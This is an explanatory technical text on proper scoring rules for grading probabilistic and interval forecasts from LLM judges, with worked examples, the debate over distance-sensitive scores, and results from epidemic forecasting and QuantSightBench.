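The *log score* is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the category that occurred. Machine-learning researchers call it log loss or cross-entropy, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes.

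The *Brier score* is Σ(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)², where *oₖ* is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others.

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) is Σ(*Pₖ* − *Oₖ*)², where *Pₖ* is the stated probability that the outcome is category *k* or lower, and *Oₖ* is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The sum stops at *K* − 1 because the last cumulative probability is always 1. Some researchers divide the total by *K* − 1 so that the score runs from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect rankings on a given scale. The figures below are not divided this way.

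Judges A and B from the opening section graded a retinal image from 0 to 4. A's probabilities were 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, giving cumulative probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95 for grades 0 to 3. If the reference grade is 2, A's RPS is 0.05² + 0.20² + (0.70 − 1)² + (0.95 − 1)² = 0.135. B put 0.96 on grade 2, 0.02 on each of grades 1 and 3, and nothing on grades 0 and 4.

| | Log | Brier | RPS |
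|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, if the grade is 2 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.135 |
| Judge B, if the grade is 2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Judge A, if the grade is 4 | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
| Judge B, if the grade is 4 | infinite | 1.92 | 1.96 |

B's infinite penalty would make its average penalty infinite, no matter how many other images the average included. This is a practical problem for LLM judges whose probabilities come from repeated runs, because a grade that never comes up in 20 runs gets a probability of zero.

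Capping the penalty avoids the infinity, but the capped score is no longer proper, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out. The organizers of FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), capped the penalty at 10. If a forecaster thinks an outcome has less than about a 1 in 22,000 chance, the penalty if that outcome occurs is 10 whether the forecaster reports the small chance or zero, so the best strategy is to report zero and move the probability elsewhere. Adding one to the count for every grade before calculating the probabilities avoids the infinity without changing the scoring rule.

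### Why the RPS is proper

Each term of the RPS is the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast: is the outcome at or below category *k*? Suppose the judge believes the answer is yes with probability *G* and reports *P*. Its expected penalty is

*G*(1 − *P*)² + (1 − *G*)*P*² = *G*(1 − *G*) + (*P* − *G*)²

The judge can't change *G*(1 − *G*), and (*P* − *G*)² is zero only if the judge reports what it believes. An honest report therefore minimizes every term, and so the total. Any other report does worse, because changing any category's probability changes at least one cumulative probability. The RPS is therefore *strictly* proper, meaning that only an honest report minimizes the expected score. With two categories there is only one threshold, and the RPS is the squared error of a single yes-or-no forecast.

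The same argument works for any proper yes-or-no score. The scoringrules documentation also defines a *ranked log score*, which sums the log scores across the thresholds.

Galdran has an example in which only the RPS separates two forecasts. The true category is 1 out of 3.

| Forecast | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 3/4, 0) | 1.39 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| (1/4, 0, 3/4) | 1.39 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

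Both forecasts give the truth a probability of 1/4, so they tie on the log score. They also tie on Brier, which adds the same three squared errors in a different order. On the RPS, the forecast that puts 3/4 two steps away costs twice as much as the one that puts it next door. (Galdran divides by *K* − 1 and prints 1/8 and 1/4. The formula gives 9/32 and 9/16 for these forecasts, and 1/8 and 1/4 if each forecast is split half and half. The ratio is the same.)

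Language model researchers have begun to use the RPS for this reason. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses it to grade the probabilities models give to four confidence labels, from low to very high. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a training reward that adds the RPS to two other proper scores when the answer is a level on a rubric.

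### Quantities and unequal buckets

When the answer is a quantity, every possible value is a threshold. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is the area under the curve of squared error across all these thresholds. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to silver deficits of 110 and 130 million ounces, and the recorded figure is 117.6 million. The cumulative probability is 0.5 between 110 and 130, so the squared error is 0.25 across that range, and the CRPS is 0.25 × 20 = 5 million ounces. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

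The CRPS has another formula, which also holds for the RPS if distance is measured in steps:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast to the outcome) − ½ (average distance between two independent draws from the forecast)

In the silver example, the average distance to the outcome is (7.6 + 12.4)/2 = 10. Two random draws from the forecast are equally likely to be 0 or 20 apart, so their average distance is 10. The score subtracts half of that, giving 10 − 5 = 5. This subtraction reduces the penalty for doubt that the forecaster has admitted.

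The RPS gives every threshold equal weight, however wide the buckets on either side of it, so the choice of buckets can decide which forecast scores better. Suppose two models forecast how many days a building permit will take, in buckets of 0–10, 10–20 and 20–100. Model P gives 50% to 0–10 and 50% to 10–20. Model Q gives 60% to 10–20 and 40% to 20–100. The permit takes 15 days.

| | Model P | Model Q |
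|---|---|---|
| RPS, three buckets | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| RPS, ten buckets of ten days | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| CRPS, in days | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Log score, three or ten buckets | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The ten-bucket scores and the CRPS assume that each model spreads its probability evenly within its original buckets. Q's 40% on a long delay is one bucket away from the outcome when there are three buckets, but up to eight away when there are ten. P therefore scores better with ten buckets, although neither forecast has changed.

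Real buckets can be more uneven than this. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes the FluSight buckets for the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. Below 13%, each bucket covers a tenth of a percentage point, and a single bucket covers everything from 13% to 100%.

An evaluator who knows the real distances between categories can multiply each threshold's squared error by a weight, as the scoringrules documentation suggests. The weighted score is still proper if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, because honest probabilities still minimize the expected value of every term. A purely ordinal scale has no distances, so the weights express a value judgment. Someone grading forecasts of medical harm might count the threshold between "severe" and "death" five times as heavily as the one between "none" and "mild".

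### The dispute over distance

Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score (RPS) in 1969. Allan Murphy proved the same year that it is strictly proper, and in 1970 showed that it is *sensitive to distance*, meaning that it penalizes probability more heavily the further it lies from the outcome. Researchers have debated whether this property is desirable, mostly in the context of football forecasts.

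Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argue that home win, draw and away win form an ordinal scale. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one goal for a draw and two for a win. All nine earlier studies they found had used scores that ignore this order. Constantinou and Fenton made up five matches, each with two forecasts and a result, and argued for which forecast deserved the better score. Only the ranked probability score (RPS) gave that forecast the better score in all five matches.

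| Forecast (home, draw, away) | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match 4, favored: (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Match 4, other: (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Match 5, favored: (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.69 | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| Match 5, other: (0.55, 0.10, 0.35) | 0.60 | 0.335 | 0.325 |

Match 5 is the controversial case, because the favored forecast gave the actual result a lower probability than the other forecast did. Constantinou and Fenton defend this choice with the example of a gambler who wants to bet that the home team won't lose. That bet would have won, and the favored forecast gave it a 95% chance, while the other gave it 65%.

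Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that nobody can tell from one result which forecast was better. If a match really has a 90% chance of a home win, a forecast of 90% is better than one of 100%, even though the 100% forecast will usually score better. A gambler who wants to bet on "home win or draw" should score forecasts of that event separately.

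Galdran, who accepts the case for distance, found an example that tests it harder. The middle of three categories occurred.

| Forecast | Log | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Lopsided: (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.69 | 0.455 | 0.205 |

The lopsided forecast has the worse RPS even though it gave the true category a higher probability. Its average distance from the outcome is smaller (0.50 steps against 0.60), but the RPS subtracts an allowance for the forecast's uncertainty, and that is smaller too (0.295 against 0.42). The RPS's sensitivity to distance therefore doesn't guarantee a better score for the forecast with the smaller average distance. A forecast is certain to get the better RPS only if its cumulative probabilities are at least as close to the outcome as the other forecast's at every threshold, and closer at one or more. Here the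 lopsided forecast is closer at the upper threshold and further away at the lower one.

Wheatcroft's point about single results applies to this example too. If the true chances are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, the lopsided forecast has an expected RPS of 0.295 and the symmetric one 0.38. If they are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the symmetric forecast has the lower expected RPS, 0.42 compared with 0.505. Over many items, the forecast that matches the true chances gets the better average RPS in both cases, and the odd result is a reason not to rely much on the score of one item.

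Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues more broadly for *local* scores, which depend only on the probability given to what happened. The log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper local scores. Du objects that the CRPS rewards outcomes near the middle of a forecast even if the forecaster thought them nearly impossible. The RPS can do the same. Suppose a judge is torn between a low and a high grade, and gives grades 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Its RPS is 0.625 if the grade is 3, which it ruled out. That is better than the 1.125 it gets if the grade is 1, to which it gave a probability of 0.25.

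Du also values the log score for being easy to interpret. If one system's average base-2 log score is better than another's by 1, that system gave twice the probability to what happened, as a geometric average. The comparison also doesn't depend on the units. Wind power rises with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other. Converting speed to power leaves the gap between two log scores unchanged but can reverse a ranking by CRPS. The permit example is a cruder version of this, in which redrawing the buckets reversed the RPS ranking but left the log scores unchanged.

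Wheatcroft also ran simulations using probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches. The true probabilities for each simulated match came from one of these real matches. A perfect forecasting system always reported the true probabilities, while a rival system reported similar ones from another match. Wheatcroft then counted how often each score ranked the perfect system first after a given number of matches. When the two systems differed by no more than 2.5 percentage points on average, the log score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With larger differences, the log score still tended to do best, and there was generally no significant difference between the Brier score and the RPS.

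The log score had a built-in advantage in this comparison. Adding up log scores amounts to comparing how likely the results were under each system, which is the most powerful test available when one of the two systems is exactly right. Real systems are all wrong to some extent, and Wheatcroft leaves that case mostly to future work. There is a little evidence in favor of the RPS. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) recounts a study of British inflation forecasts in which the RPS was better than a Brier-type score at telling individual forecasters apart.

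Different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 80%. Their expected Brier scores are both 0.22. Machete proves that the log score favors the forecaster who errs toward uncertainty. Here that is the one who said 60%, with an expected log score of 0.632 against 0.639 (lower is better). If they say 50% and 90% instead, the gap grows to 0.69 against 0.76.

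These differences also appear when a score is used for training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on yes-or-no questions about real events, using five proper scores. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score got the best log score and the lowest calibration error. Differences in overall accuracy were smaller.

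*Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, a 2024 review of football forecasting, still calls the value of accounting for distance between categories a topic of debate. For AI judges, Constantinou and Fenton's gambler example is a better argument than Wheatcroft allows. One hospital may refer patients at retinal grade 2 and another at grade 3. An evaluator who doesn't know which cut-off people will use can't choose a single one to score, but the RPS scores the probabilities at every cut-off. If people will act differently on each category, the log score is the more natural choice. Du recommends always including the log score. The same probabilities yield both scores, so an evaluator can report them side by side and look into any case where they disagree.

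### Galdran's repair

Galdran treats the symmetric forecast's win as a flaw in the RPS, and adds a complaint about how fast the penalty grows. A judge that is certain and wrong gets an RPS of 1 if it is one step out and 2 if it is two steps out, whereas quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the distance. The proposed replacement is the *squared absolute RPS* (sa-RPS), which adds up the absolute errors at the thresholds and squares the total:

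sa-RPS = (Σ|*Pₖ* − *Oₖ*|)²

This gives the symmetric forecast 0.6² = 0.36 and the lopsided one 0.5² = 0.25, so the lopsided forecast now wins. (The paper scales the score in two different ways, neither of which affects the ranking.)

The repaired score isn't proper. Suppose a judge believes three categories have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It can report these probabilities or falsely report 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

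| Outcome | Chance | sa-RPS, honest report | sa-RPS, false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.6 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Category 2 | 0.3 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Category 3 | 0.1 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| Expected | | 0.522 | 0.450 |

Under sa-RPS, the false report scores better than the honest one if category 2 occurs, and no worse otherwise. Under the ordinary RPS, the honest report has the better expected score, 0.33 against 0.35. If category 3 stood for severe harm, a judge graded by sa-RPS would do better to report that severe harm is impossible than to report its actual estimate of 10%.

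The total inside the brackets is the forecast's average distance from the outcome, so sa-RPS keeps the first part of the RPS but drops the allowance for doubt. Without that allowance, a judge gains nothing by reporting that it is unsure. It can always do at least as well by putting all its probability on the one or two categories closest to the average of its beliefs. The average of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is category 1.5, hence the even split between categories 1 and 2. A judge that believes 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 can lower its expected penalty from 0.744 to 0.6 by claiming to be certain of the middle category.

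In effect, sa-RPS evaluates only the average of the forecast. An evaluator who wants a squared penalty can apply one more openly by squaring the difference between the judge's average category and the outcome. That method is proper, but two forecasts with the same average score the same, so it should be reported alongside the RPS or the log score. *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* constructs families of scores that are both strictly proper and sensitive to distance, so an evaluator can give credit for near misses without giving judges a reason to misreport their probabilities.

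The design of Galdran's experiments keeps them from revealing this problem. Galdran trained a neural network on heart scans with three grades of valve disease and on retinal images with five grades, and used each score to sort the test predictions from worst to best. Galdran then gradually removed the worst predictions, took the most likely grade for each remaining image, and recomputed two metrics, QWK and *expected cost* (an average penalty for errors). A good score should rank the bad predictions among the worst, so that the metrics improve quickly as predictions are removed. The table gives the area under each curve.

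| Score used for sorting | QWK, heart (higher is better) | Cost, heart (lower is better) | QWK, retina | Cost, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
| Log | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |
| sa-RPS | 14.95 | 2.53 | 17.86 | 1.88 |

The two order-sensitive scores clearly beat the other two, but the test is partly circular. QWK penalizes distant errors most, and the RPS ranks distant errors first for removal, so removing them was likely to raise QWK faster. The sa-RPS squares the distance, which brings it even closer to QWK. Its lead over the RPS on the heart scans (0.19) is smaller than the variation Galdran reports for either score (0.25 and 0.28). The network was also trained on the log score, and its predictions were fixed before the sorting began, so the test gave no opportunity for misreporting.

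The experiment is better evidence for using these scores to find serious errors. In the retinal prediction with the worst RPS, the model put most of the probability on the highest grade when the true grade was the lowest. In the one with the worst log score, the true grade was also the lowest, but the model placed the image just one grade too high. Someone with time to check only a few images would rather see the first, and a score doesn't have to be proper to sort fixed predictions.

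### Credit for adjacent buckets

A more popular way to reward near misses is to count them as hits. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight used a *multibin log score*, the logarithm of the total probability a forecast gave to the correct bucket and its neighbors. Forecasts of when the season would start or peak got credit for one week on either side. Forecasts of the level of illness got credit for five buckets on either side, or half a percentage point. The organizers wanted to measure accuracy of practical significance. FluSight didn't reverse the sign of the logarithm, so higher scores are better and 0 is perfect.

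*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows that this score rewards false certainty. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If the forecaster reports those probabilities, it gets ln(2/3) when the peak is in week 3 or 5 and ln(1) = 0 when it is in week 4, an average of −0.270. If it instead claims to be certain of week 4, it gets 0, the best possible score, in all three cases, because the score also counts probability assigned to the weeks next to the correct one.

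The report with the best expected score can even favor a different week from the one the forecaster thinks most likely. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster believes week 2 has a 60% chance and week 3 only 20%, with the rest spread over weeks 4 to 6. Reporting these beliefs honestly gives an expected score of −0.417. The forecaster can raise this to −0.256 by reporting a 91% chance of week 3 and a 9% chance of week 5, because probability placed on week 3 also earns credit if the outcome is week 2 or 4.

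Bracher then tried the trick on real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. Reworking them to suit the score raised their average on all seven quantities in the contest, including from −0.30 to −0.19 for the level of illness one week ahead. The reworked forecasts had spikes of probability with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official.

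Bracher strongly doubts that anyone gamed the score on purpose, but points out that teams could do so without noticing if they tune their models to a metric. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S.*, which reports on a group of FluSight teams, accepts that the score isn't strictly proper and says that the teams didn't modify their forecasts to exploit it. Most of the individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but the combined forecasts were tuned to the multibin score, which is what Bracher was worried about. FluSight switched to the ordinary log score in 2019/20.

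Evaluators of AI judges run into the same problem if they give full credit for probability within one grade of the reference. On a scale from 1 to 5, probability on grade 2 earns credit when the reference is 1, 2 or 3, whereas probability on grade 1 earns credit only when it is 1 or 2. A judge that believes the chances of grades 1, 2 and 3 are 60%, 30% and 10% would get a perfect score by putting 100% on grade 2. Training or selecting judges this way would therefore encourage central-tendency bias. As Bracher advises for flu forecasts, evaluators should score judges with a proper rule and report the share within one grade as a supplement for readers who find it easier to understand.

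## Scoring ranges: coverage, width and the interval score

When a judge answers with ranges, the usual first check is *coverage*, the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a judge states 90% confidence on 1,000 questions, about 900 of the true values should fall inside its ranges. If only 700 do, the ranges are too narrow for that confidence.

A judge asked for 90% ranges can get perfect coverage without knowing anything or giving any useful answers. It can answer "minus infinity to infinity" on 90% of the questions and give an impossible range, such as a negative number of deaths, on the rest.

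Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the misses. If a judge's 90% ranges miss ten times in a hundred, the true value may fall above the range five times and below it five times, or above it all ten times, in which case the judge's forecasts run too low. Counting misses above and below the range separately distinguishes the two cases.

Counting hits is a sound way to score ranges only if they all have the same width. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) prove in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, when the width is fixed, counting hits rewards a forecaster for placing the range where the outcome is most likely to fall, and that it is essentially the only score that does so. If forecasters choose the width themselves, the score has to penalize wider ranges.

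### The interval score

Robert Winkler proposed such a score in 1972. For a range from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, the *interval score* is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from *y* to the nearer bound, if *y* is outside the range)

Lower scores are better. α is the judge's stated chance that the range misses the true value, so a 90% range has an α of 0.1, and each unit of distance between the true value and the range adds 2/0.1 = 20 to the score. Here are the scores of two 90% ranges.

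| Range | Truth is 55 | Truth is 61 | Truth is 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 1 = 40 | 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 |
| 20 to 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Coverage is the same whether the miss is at 61 or 65. On the interval score, the narrow range still does better than the wide one when it misses by 1, equally well when it misses by 2, and much worse when it misses by 5.

### Why honest bounds score best

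Suppose a judge is deciding where to put the upper bound of a 90% range. Raising the bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 if the truth is higher still. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the judge thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper bound is the value that the judge thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. By the same reasoning, the best lower bound is the value that the judge thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below.

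The formal version uses *quantile loss*, also called pinball loss, which scores a single quantile. If a judge reports *q* as the value that the truth should fall below with probability τ, the loss is

- τ × (*y* − *q*) if the truth is above *q*
- (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if the truth is below *q*

For the 95% quantile, each unit of error adds 0.95 to the loss when the truth is above the reported value *q* and 0.05 when it is below. As *q* rises, the expected loss changes at the rate P(*Y* ≤ *q*) − τ, where *Y* is the true value and τ is the quantile level, here 0.95. This rate is zero when P(*Y* ≤ *q*) = τ, so reporting the quantile honestly gives the lowest expected loss.

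The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses for the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. At 90% confidence, if the true value is inside the range, the loss is 0.05 × (*y* − *l*) for the lower bound and 0.05 × (*u* − *y*) for the upper one. Their sum is 0.05 × (*u* − *l*), and multiplying by 20 gives the width. If the true value is above the range, the sum is 0.05 × (*u* − *l*) + (*y* − *u*), and multiplying by 20 gives the width plus 20 times the distance from the upper bound to the true value. Reporting quantiles honestly minimizes the expected loss for each bound, so it also minimizes the expected interval score.

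To illustrate the optimum, suppose 100 questions have percentages as answers, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a judge with only this information gives the same 90% range for every question.

| Range | Coverage | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 to 95 | 90% | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 0 to 90 | 90% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 25 to 75 | 50% | 50 | 125 | 175 |

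The range from 5 to 95 has the best score. A judge that games coverage by answering "0 to 100" on 90 of the 100 questions and "exactly 0" on the other ten also has 90% coverage. If the true answers to those ten average 50, their scores average 20 × 50 = 1,000. The judge's average score over all the questions is then (90 × 100 + 10 × 1,000)/100 = 190, twice the honest judge's.

The score evaluates only the two bounds. Two judges who give the same 5% and 95% quantiles get the same score, even if one thinks the truth is most likely near the middle of the range and the other thinks it is near one end. For this reason, the scoringrules documentation describes scores of this kind as proper but generally not strictly proper.

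### Equal tails or the shortest range

In the table above, the ranges 5 to 95 and 0 to 90 have the same width and coverage, but 5 to 95 scores better because the interval score rewards an *equal-tailed* range, which leaves the same probability on each side. Many people would instead take "a 90% range" to mean the *shortest* range with a 90% chance of containing the truth.

The equal-tailed range and the shortest range are the same for a symmetric bell curve but differ for skewed quantities. Suppose a judge believes that a repair will take 10 days on average and that shorter times are more likely than longer ones (an exponential distribution). The equal-tailed 90% range is 0.5 to 30.0 days, and the shortest is 0 to 23.0 days. The shortest range is 22% narrower and equally likely to contain the actual repair time, but its expected interval score is worse (43.0 against 39.7) because the 10%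 of repairs that take longer than 23.0 days can take much longer.

It would be natural to look for another score that rewards the shortest range. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that none exists for many classes of distribution that matter in practice. They discuss an example that explains why. Suppose a judge gives a 90% chance to values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% to values between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% range is 0 to 1. Now suppose the judge has a slight doubt, and gives a 1% weight to a second theory in which the 90% is spread between 0 and 2. The chance of a value between 0 and 1 falls just below 90%, and the shortest range jumps to 0 to 2. A forecast's expected score can't jump like that, because it changes in proportion to the doubt. Any score that clearly favored "0 to 1" before the doubt would still favor it just after, when it is the wrong answer. (For some smooth distributions,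 such as mixtures of bell curves, the question is still open.)

Evaluators should therefore ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles instead of "a 90% range". In QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko prompt models for a prediction interval with a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, but don't specify which kind of interval. A model that truthfully gave its shortest range would score worse on skewed quantities.

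### Several ranges at once

A judge that reports many quantiles supplies several ranges, and the *weighted interval score* combines them. For *K* ranges and a median *m*, it is

[½ × |*y* − *m*| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score of range *k*)] / (*K* + ½)

The opening section gave a seven-quantile forecast of the silver deficit: 90, 95, 105, 115, 127, 140 and 150 million ounces. The recorded figure was 117.6. The last column uses a hypothetical figure of 145 instead.

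| Part of the forecast | Truth is 117.6 | Truth is 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 115 | ½ × 2.6 = 1.3 | ½ × 30 = 15 |
| 50% range, 105 to 127 | 0.25 × 22 = 5.5 | 0.25 × (22 + 4 × 18) = 23.5 |
| 80% range, 95 to 140 | 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 | 0.1 × (45 + 10 × 5) = 9.5 |
| 90% range, 90 to 150 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 |
| Total divided by 3.5 | 4.1 | 14.6 |

The score is in the units of the question, here millions of ounces. With these weights, it equals twice the average quantile loss over the seven quantiles. With a median and no ranges, it is the absolute error, and with many evenly spaced ranges it approaches the CRPS. An evaluator can also report its parts separately. If the truth is 145, the widths contribute 3.7 of the total 14.6, and the other 10.9 is a penalty for forecasting too low.

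Epidemiologists adopted this score during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in their field. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, asked for a median and eleven ranges. Case numbers varied too much between places and over time for it to be practical to divide the scale into buckets in advance, as the FluSight influenza contest had done.

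*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* gives a real example in which coverage and the weighted interval score favor different models. Two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, forecast the share of American doctor visits due to flu-like illness one week ahead in the 2016/17 season. SARIMA's 80% ranges contained 88% of the outcomes and KCDE's contained all of them, so SARIMA was closer to the 80% target. But KCDE had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because the two models' ranges were about equally wide and SARIMA's penalties for misses were larger.

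The weighted score penalizes large misses less than the score for a single 90% range does. Multiplying the penalty of 2/α by the weight of α/2 gives 1, so once the truth lies outside every range, each further unit adds 1 to the score, as it would to the absolute error. A forecaster who treats extreme outcomes as nearly impossible can therefore receive only a mild penalty when one occurs. Among 26 FluSight models, two from one team had comparatively good interval-based scores but exceptionally poor log scores. Their central forecasts were accurate, but they gave far too little probability to the tails.

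Whether the leniency is a fault depends on the use. The same paper gives an example with two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has an average of 60, and the second has an average of 80 and a smaller spread. The first gets a slightly better log score because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible. The second gets the better (lower) weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3, according to Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*. If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Neither was nearly enough, but the second forecast would have been more useful.

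### Logarithms for questions of different sizes

The interval score is in the units of the question, so averaging it over unrelated questions is almost meaningless. The silver range from 90 to 150 has a width of 60 if the answer is in millions of ounces and 60 million if it is in ounces. In the second case, the silver question alone would determine the ranking of the judges.

QuantSightBench solves this by taking the logarithm of both bounds and of the true value before scoring. The width becomes ln(150) − ln(90) = ln(150/90) = 0.51 in either unit. The penalty for a miss also depends on a ratio, so a true value of 200 would add 20 × ln(200/150) = 5.8.

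The score stays proper because logarithms preserve order. If a judge gives the deficit a 5% chance of exceeding 150, it must also give the deficit's logarithm a 5% chance of exceeding ln(150), so the same honest bounds are still best. An equal-tailed range stays equal-tailed after taking logarithms, but the shortest range generally does not stay the shortest, which is another reason to avoid asking for it.

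However, judges' rankings can change between the ordinary scale and the log scale. Suppose the truth is 100, and one judge says 50 to 105 while another says 95 to 160. The first judge's range is narrower on the ordinary scale (55 against 65), but the second judge's is narrower on the log scale (0.52 against 0.74), because 160 is less than twice 95 while 105 is more than twice 50.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, compared scores on the ordinary and log scales for seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. For a single forecast, the two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order. Averages over many forecasts differed considerably, because large countries and epidemic peaks dominate the average on the ordinary scale. The ordinary scale penalized models heavily for missing a downturn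 after a peak, but only lightly for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. The log scale penalized missing the start of a wave more than missing a downturn. The combined forecast that the organizers recommended came first on both scales.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* argues for scoring on the ordinary scale. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should receive a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and a purely relative measure treats the two errors alike. This is a strong argument for forecasts of the same quantity in different places. But a benchmark that mixes silver, climate finance and deaths in a plane crash has no common unit, so the log scale is the better choice there.

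The logarithm has to be applied to the ranges and true values before they are scored. Bosse and colleagues show with simulated data that taking the logarithm of the finished scores makes overconfident models look best, because it shrinks large penalties and turns the very small scores of narrow ranges that contain the true value into very large rewards. Dividing each score by the true value, another way to remove the units, can also make a score improper.

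Zeros are also a problem on a log scale. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a range from 0 to 5 is infinitely wide. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. The number added affects the results, because when they added 0.001 instead, the smallest countries got the most weight. An evaluator needs a different method for quantities that can be negative, such as a budget balance.

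### QuantSightBench and the price of a miss

Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 news articles before answering. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 (76.4%) and GPT-5.4 (75.3%), and DeepSeek v3.2 came last with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance could move each figure by only about 2.5 points in either direction, which is too little to explain the shortfall. The models tested are from an earlier generation than the strongest models of late 2026.

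The models gave wider ranges on questions where their central estimates were worse, but they did not widen them enough. Average coverage fell from about 86% on questions where a model made one round of searches to 65% where it made five, probably because models searched longer on harder questions. Coverage was also lower for larger answers. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

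A separate test gave the models background information but no search tool, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. These are the results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Coverage | Log interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.98% | 7.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.66% | 7.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.55% | 6.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.03% | 8.29 |

GPT-5.1 covers more outcomes than Opus 4.5 but has a worse score. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have almost identical coverage, yet their scores are more than a point apart. In each pair, the model with the worse score must have wider ranges, misses that are further off, or both. Suppose GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 both gave ranges with an average log width of 1, meaning that the upper bound is typically 2.7 times the lower. Then GPT-5.1's misses would have to be off by a factor of about 3.8 on average, and Opus 4.5's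 by about 2.8. In that case, an evaluator who chose GPT-5.1 for its coverage would get fewer misses, but they would be larger on average.

The reversal between the two models disappears at medium reasoning effort, where GPT-5.1 led on both measures, with 78.38% coverage and a score of 6.97 against 69.72% and 7.05. A similar reversal appears in the test with the search tool, where GPT-5.4 had higher coverage than Opus 4.6 (75.33% against 73.60%) but a worse score (7.32 against 7.00). The difference in coverage there is small enough to be due to chance.

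The log interval score also casts doubt on Qin and Andriushchenko's claim that newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, which they base on coverage. When both models could search, GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than GPT-5.1 (75.3% against 74.6%) but a worse log interval score.

All these scores are surprisingly poor. With natural logarithms, a range that always contains the truth scores 7.42 when its upper bound is about 1,700 times its lower bound. A model that divided its best guess by 32 for the lower bound and multiplied it by 32 for the upper would score 6.9 if those ranges always contained the truth. That would beat GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the comparisons above, though such wide ranges would have little practical use.

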